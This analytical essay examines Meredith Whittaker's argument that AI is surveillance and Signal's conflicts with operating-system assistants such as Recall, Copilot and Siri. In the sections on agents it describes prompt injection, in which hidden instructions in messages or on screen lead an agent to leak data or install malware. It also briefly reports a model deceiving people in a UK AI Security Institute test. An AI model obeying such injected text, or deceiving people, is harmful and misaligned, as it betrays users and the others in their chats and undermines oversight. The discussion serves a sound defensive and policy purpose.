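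Language models are the hardest AI systems to explain by surveillance. TIME notes that companies scrape text and images from the web, often without consent. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books. Taking people's work without asking may be unjust, but it is a different wrong from tracking their behaviour, and most books contain nothing about the private lives of a company's users.

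Whittaker's case is stronger once people use the models, because they type confidential information into them and the company can usually read it. A few services, such as Confer, encrypt conversations to prevent this. At a New York event covered in Axios' *Signal's Meredith Whittaker*, she predicted that the cost of AI would push companies to sell personal information. Something close to that has happened, though it doesn't amount to selling the conversations themselves. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the ads they see, and OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026.

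*Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (2025) argues that competition pushes every profit-driven AI company towards surveillance, and that handing over personal data will almost inevitably become a condition of using AI. But companies also sell business subscriptions that promise to keep customers' data out of training, so at least some buyers can pay to avoid this. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), which cites Whittaker, calls the AI boom a "surveillance bubble". It attributes OpenAI's $300 billion valuation, at a time of heavy losses, to the expected value of access to billions of people's behavioural data. The valuation alone can't show whether investors were betting on that data or on subscriptions and sales to businesses.

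If someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it offline, no company sees the prompts, even though the model was trained on the same mixture of web text and books. Whittaker said in February 2026 that large language models "aren't small enough to run on-device". That is true of the largest ones, but people had been running smaller ones on laptops for almost three years. Running a model locally protects the user's privacy, but not necessarily anyone else's. An employer could privately use such a model to profile job applicants from their posts, and Whittaker's argument from inference would still apply in full.

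Advertising and face recognition fit Whittaker's account best. An ad system learns from what people click and buy, then predicts what will influence them. Clearview AI copied billions of photographs from social media and other websites so that police could identify a stranger from a picture. The training and use theses are both true of Clearview, but the origin thesis fits it only loosely, because it was a small start-up with no advertising platform.

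### Signal's own exception

Whittaker accepts that some AI is not surveillance, and gives the example of a Signal feature that can find and blur the faces in a photo before the user shares it. Signal's founder, Moxie Marlinspike, announced the feature in *Blur tools for Signal* (moxie0, 2020) in June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd. All the processing happens on the phone. The software misses some faces, so users can also paint over them by hand. Whittaker says the feature clearly protects privacy because it keeps people in a crowd out of databases like Clearview's.

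She means this as a narrow exception, for a small model that does one job without sending data anywhere. Still, it shows that the use thesis isn't true of all AI. It also counts against inferring a system's use from its origin, since the 2020 version got its face detection from software libraries that Google and Apple built into Android and iOS. Whittaker rightly judges the feature by what it does to the people in the picture, and AlphaFold would also pass that test.

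### Surveillance or concentrated power?

Her reply about open models is a 2024 paper in Nature, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, written with David Gray Widder and Sarah Myers West. The three examined the models, data, labour, software frameworks and computing power that an AI system needs. They concluded that openness does not by itself loosen the hold of a few companies on AI, a point she repeated in her 2026 interview on open-source AI. For instance, the two best-known frameworks for building AI came from Meta and Google.

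Others support this part of her case. Shearer and Davies write that even supposedly open projects depend closely on big technology firms' infrastructure. An article in Lawfare calls "open-source AI" a misnomer for models like Meta's Llama. Whittaker made a similar point to the AI Now Institute, saying that OpenAI had to form a relationship with a big company because it could not build its models without a cloud like Microsoft's.

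This is a strong answer to anyone who expects open models to break up the industry, but it doesn't address the objection that running an open model on a home computer isn't surveillance. The owner may depend on Nvidia for the chip and on Meta for the model, but neither company reads the prompts. Whittaker has replaced a claim about surveillance with one about concentrated power, and either can exist without the other. AlphaFold came from one of the most powerful companies in the world and isn't a surveillance tool, while Clearview was a tiny company that conducted surveillance on a huge scale.

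Whittaker's keynote already described AI as a way to profit from both data and "infrastructural monopolies", so she did not invent the claim about power to escape the objection. But the word "surveillance" then covers only the data half of her account, and the infrastructure half does more to explain systems like AlphaFold.

Critics of the phrase "surveillance capitalism" have long made similar arguments, though against Shoshana Zuboff rather than Whittaker. Zuboff is the scholar who made the term famous as a name for businesses that turn human experience into behavioural data. Evgeny Morozov reviewed her book in 2019 and, according to getAbstract's *Capitalism's New Clothes*, thought it stressed surveillance at the expense of capitalism. Cory Doctorow, in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), blames monopoly and doubts that the companies are as good at manipulating people as they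 tell their advertisers. Schneier (2020), in *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, answered that surveillance and monopoly both matter. The legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, in *The Law of Informational Capitalism*, faults Zuboff for neglecting how law creates private power. That objection hardly applies to Whittaker, whose account of the history begins with a government policy.

Srnicek's argument is the most awkward for her because it concerns AI itself. He argues that data is not the main reason a few firms dominate. He cites a 2018 OpenAI analysis, which found that the computing power used to train the largest models had grown 300,000-fold since 2012. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together spent $73.5 billion on capital investment in 2019. Skilled staff were also scarce and expensive. The economist Maximilian Kasy likewise lists computing power, expertise and energy alongside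 data as the inputs that give their owners control over AI.

What governments should do depends partly on which explanation is right. Whittaker's preferred remedy is privacy law, which would directly restrict Clearview and the advertising platforms but barely affect a company whose advantage comes from its data centres and whose models learn from protein structures or machine-checked proofs. To reduce that company's power, a government would need other tools, such as competition law or publicly owned computing.

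## Can Signal keep its distance from AI agents?

Signal can refuse to put AI in its own app, but it can't stop an operating system from reading what the app displays unless the system's maker lets Signal block it. Whittaker's warning about AI agents rests on this weakness. Her technical argument is sound, and Apple's and Microsoft's own documents support much of it. The objections are mostly about how much the danger matters, who should be allowed to accept it, and whether better engineering could reduce it.

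### One message, from sender to screen

Suppose a source sends a journalist a Signal message that names a meeting place. End-to-end encryption protects the message all the way to the journalist's phone, where the app decrypts it so the operating system can display it. Any software on the phone with enough permission can then read the text. An assistant built into the operating system may well have that permission, so it could read the message without breaking the encryption.

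A 2026 incident that didn't involve AI showed the same weakness. The FBI recovered disappearing Signal messages because Apple's iOS had kept their text in its notification database after the app deleted them. Whittaker said Signal had asked Apple to fix this. Apple did so in iOS 26.4.2, almost two weeks after the news broke, according to PhoneArena's *Apple fixes security flaw that allowed FBI to extract disappearing Signal messages*.

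An agent is more dangerous than a forgotten database because it can act on what it reads. An attacker could use prompt injection to make it send them the meeting place. Whittaker told Nolan that giving agents access to Signal messages "nullifies our reason for being". A source who has switched off every AI feature may still be exposed by an agent on the journalist's phone.

### Recall, Copilot and Siri

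Microsoft Recall takes a snapshot of a Windows user's screen every few seconds and stores it in a searchable database. In June 2024 Whittaker called it "a dangerous honeypot for hackers". According to Axios, Microsoft said that users could delete snapshots and exclude particular apps. The company withdrew Recall after an outcry over security and brought it back in 2025. Microsoft says the new version stores and analyses the snapshots on the computer itself, encrypts them, and runs only if the user turns it on. This addresses the fear that Microsoft collects the snapshots, but it does less for people whose messages appear on someone else's screen, because they have no say in whether that person uses Recall.

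Users could exclude Signal from Recall, but Microsoft gave Signal's developers no dedicated setting for doing so. jlund (2025) explained their workaround in the Signal blog post *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall*. On Windows 11, Signal's app by default sets a flag normally used to protect films from copying, which makes any screenshot of its window blank. According to Microsoft's developer documentation, the flag also keeps content out of Recall. Microsoft already excluded private browser windows from Recall by default, so it could presumably have done the same for private messaging apps.

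Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, predicted that people might let Copilot, the company's assistant, do all their Christmas shopping. In a June 2026 interview with Bloomberg, Whittaker described the access Copilot would need if it listened in on a family group chat to learn who wanted what. According to Сизов (2026), in *Мередіт Віттакер*, a Ukrainian report on the interview, she listed her credit card, browser, Signal, home address and calendar, and the power to message her siblings in her name. She said such a system would be a kind of backdoor for Signal.

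"Backdoor" is a debatable word for this. It usually means a hidden way into a system, or one a government has demanded, whereas the user would knowingly authorise a shopping agent. But her siblings wouldn't know that a machine was reading the chat, so the effect on them would be much the same. Microsoft also acknowledges the security risk. In November 2025 it warned on its support page for experimental Windows agents that malicious content in a document or on the screen could override an agent's instructions and make it leak data or install malware. Microsoft left those agents off by default.

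Siri is the closest of the three to what Whittaker fears. Apple (2026) announced a new version, Siri AI, in June as part of iOS 27. It can search a user's messages, emails and photos, carry out tasks across apps, and answer questions about whatever is on the screen. Its search covers another company's app only if the developers connect the app to Spotlight, Apple's search index, so Signal is left out unless its developers connect it. Screen reading is harder for Signal to avoid, because a user can open a chat and ask Siri to summarise the text on the screen.

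Developers seem to have little control over whether Siri can access content in their apps. In 2024 Apple gave them a tool for offering on-screen content to Siri, as reported in MacRumors' *Apple Preparing for Upcoming Siri Onscreen Awareness Feature* (2024). In August 2026 a developer asked on Apple's forum how a password manager could hide secrets from Siri (*Can I prevent Siri from "seeing" specific parts of my app?*). The developer had looked at two existing tools for sensitive content, but neither seemed to apply. In another forum post, *App Review Guidelines 2.5.1 / 2.5.2*, a different developer points out that iOS has no public equivalent of the Android setting that lets an app block screen capture. Two developers' posts are thin evidence, but they match Whittaker's complaint.

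iPhone users have more control than developers. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* describes a switch for each app that stops Siri from learning how they use it. Apple presents this as a control on Siri's suggestions, so it may not stop Siri from reading the screen on request. Apple processes some requests on the phone and sends harder ones to servers it calls Private Cloud Compute, where, Apple promises, it can neither see nor keep the data. Users can export a log of the requests that went there. In the EU, Signal's users don't yet face the new Siri on their phones. Apple (2026) has withheld it from iPhones and iPads there and blames the regulators, though it offers Siri AI on Macs.

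### What she wants from the platforms

In August 2026 Whittaker predicted that within a year or two Signal might no longer be able to operate "with integrity". She wants operating systems to let apps opt out of their agents. jlund had made the same demand on Signal's behalf in 2025, and added that Signal would have to stop supporting any platform that became unsuitable for private apps. Whittaker told Nolan that companies release agents without proper security review because they have spent so much on AI infrastructure that they need to keep impressing investors.

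Her forecast will be hard to check because she didn't define "integrity". The record so far is better than the forecast suggests. Signal found a way to block Recall, and Apple fixed the notification flaw. EFF, a US digital-rights group, notes that Signal has not adopted an integration that lets Google's Gemini assistant write and send messages in other secure messaging apps. But the first two successes depended on the platform's owner. Microsoft could change what the film-protection flag does, and Apple could have left the notification flaw unfixed. A guaranteed opt-out would remove much of that uncertainty, and assistants would still work in every other app.

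### Convenience and consent

An opt-out controlled by developers would also let Signal overrule its users, some of whom may want an assistant that works across all their apps. Scientific American's *Apple's new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* describes a demonstration in which Siri planned a party around a match. Without the user opening an app, Siri suggested dishes from the two competing countries, drafted an invitation for a group chat, and found a mention of coconut cookies in old messages, which an assistant with no access to messages couldn't do.

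Whittaker's direct answer, which she gave to Nolan, is that "no one wants AI in their messaging app." She dismissed the benefits as "yawn-inducing conveniences". She overstates the lack of demand, since Nolan found that consumers had mixed views, with some interest in translation and summaries. Meta, which has put AI into WhatsApp, says its assistant can't read messages unless someone sends them to it.

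Whittaker said in the Bloomberg interview that she occasionally uses AI tools to format documents but doesn't ask them questions. She takes her thinking and writing seriously, and doesn't want a system that averages what already exists to interfere with working out an idea. SC Media's *Signal president warns about AI chatbot privacy risks* also reports this distinction between formatting and asking questions. Her habit is consistent with her warning, since handing over one document is very different from giving an agent permanent access to everything. But it shows that she, too, finds some of AI's conveniences worth having.

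A better reply, inferred from Whittaker's family-chat example, is that one user's consent doesn't cover the other people in a chat. In a group of ten, one person's settings can expose what the other nine wrote.

The reply about consent has limits, because Signal has never been able to stop a recipient from showing a message to a friend or photographing the screen. Asking Siri to summarise one conversation is fairly similar to showing it to a friend. The reply is much stronger against Recall, which copies everything by default once someone turns it on, and against a shopping agent that reads the family chat for weeks.

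Signal also argues that its users include people in danger. jlund mentions human rights workers and writes that for millions of people privacy is "an existential matter". This is a good reason for strict default settings but a weaker one for stopping users from changing them, and Signal does let people turn its block off on Windows.

### Could private AI solve the problem?

Engineers can also run AI in ways that hide the data from the company providing it. An on-device model doesn't need to send data anywhere. Larger models can run on protected cloud servers, such as those described in Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. These servers keep nothing after responding to a request, Apple's staff have no special access to them while they run, and outside researchers can inspect the software. In 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres for its most demanding work, including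 tasks in which the AI uses tools as an agent does. It planned to phase in full protections there over the summer.

According to EFF, Google by default stores what people do in Gemini, allows staff to review it, and trains its products on it. Even when users turn that setting off, Google keeps the interactions for 72 hours. It says it doesn't review the messages in them, but EFF found no technical barrier to stop it.

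Moxie Marlinspike, who founded Signal, has built and runs Confer, an AI chat service whose conversations, he says, only the user can read. He told the economist Tyler Cowen that ChatGPT and Claude aren't private but that the big laboratories could build a private service. Constantin (2026), in *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*, reports that he also attacked how AI companies look for misuse. He said they score what users do for "badness" and send the worst cases to human reviewers.

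Marlinspike wants companies to monitor the models instead, using narrow models that each look for one kind of bad behaviour. This might catch a model that deceives people, as Claude Mythos 5 did in the UK AI Security Institute's test, but it could easily miss a person who splits a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions. Marlinspike dislikes surveillance as much as Whittaker does, but he responded by building an AI product, while she has kept Signal away from such products.

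Whittaker responds to the idea of a Signal chatbot by saying that Signal holds no data to feed one. That explains why Signal couldn't train a model on its users' messages, but not why it couldn't offer a service like Confer, which could run a model someone else trained. A better reason for caution is that a chatbot would give Signal one more system to secure, though this is an inference and not something she has said.

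Answering for Signal, jlund says a model on someone's own computer isn't automatically safe, because with the right permissions it could scan their files and build a profile for targeted advertising. Agents raise a further problem, because private computing controls who can see the data while the model works but not what the agent does next. Hidden instructions could make an agent email the meeting place to a stranger whether the model runs on the phone or on a protected server. Confer is good evidence that a company can build a private chatbot, but building an agent that attackers can't manipulate is harder, and neither Confer nor Private Cloud Compute solves that problem.

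### Screen readers

Signal's block on Windows screenshots can cause problems for disabled people, as jlund admitted when Signal introduced it, because screen readers and magnifiers may not work properly while it is on. Anyone can turn the block off after a warning, and Signal's *Screen Security* help page advises them to switch off Recall first or add Signal to Recall's list of excluded apps. A blind user may therefore need several extra steps to get the privacy that a sighted user gets automatically.

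Signal blames Microsoft for not providing finer controls, which could have let it block Recall without blocking screen readers. That is fair, although Signal chose to turn the block on for everyone. The opt-out Whittaker wants could cause the same problem if it were too crude. Some blind people may come to rely on an assistant that describes the screen aloud, and an app that blocked every assistant would block theirs. The control would have to distinguish between a tool that reads a message to the user and one that stores the message or passes it on.

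### Rented servers

In October 2025 a failure at Amazon's cloud business disrupted Signal and many other services. The outage drew attention to Signal's practice of renting servers from the big technology companies whose power its president, Whittaker, criticises. She replied that few alternatives exist, because a service that carries messages and calls instantly around the world needs infrastructure that only a handful of companies own. Her reply is consistent with her argument about concentrated power in AI, but Signal remains vulnerable to such outages.

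Signal's dependence on Amazon is less dangerous to privacy than its dependence on operating systems. The messages on Amazon's servers are encrypted, so Signal can rent servers from a company it doesn't trust, and the outage interrupted people's conversations without exposing them. Encryption doesn't protect messages from Apple, Google or Microsoft in the same way, because their operating systems have to display them. Whittaker's published replies on the outage don't draw this contrast, so the defence is inferred, but it answers the charge of hypocrisy better than the shortage of alternatives does. Signal could also move to another cloud if it had to, whereas nearly all of its users read their messages on a system made by one of those three companies.
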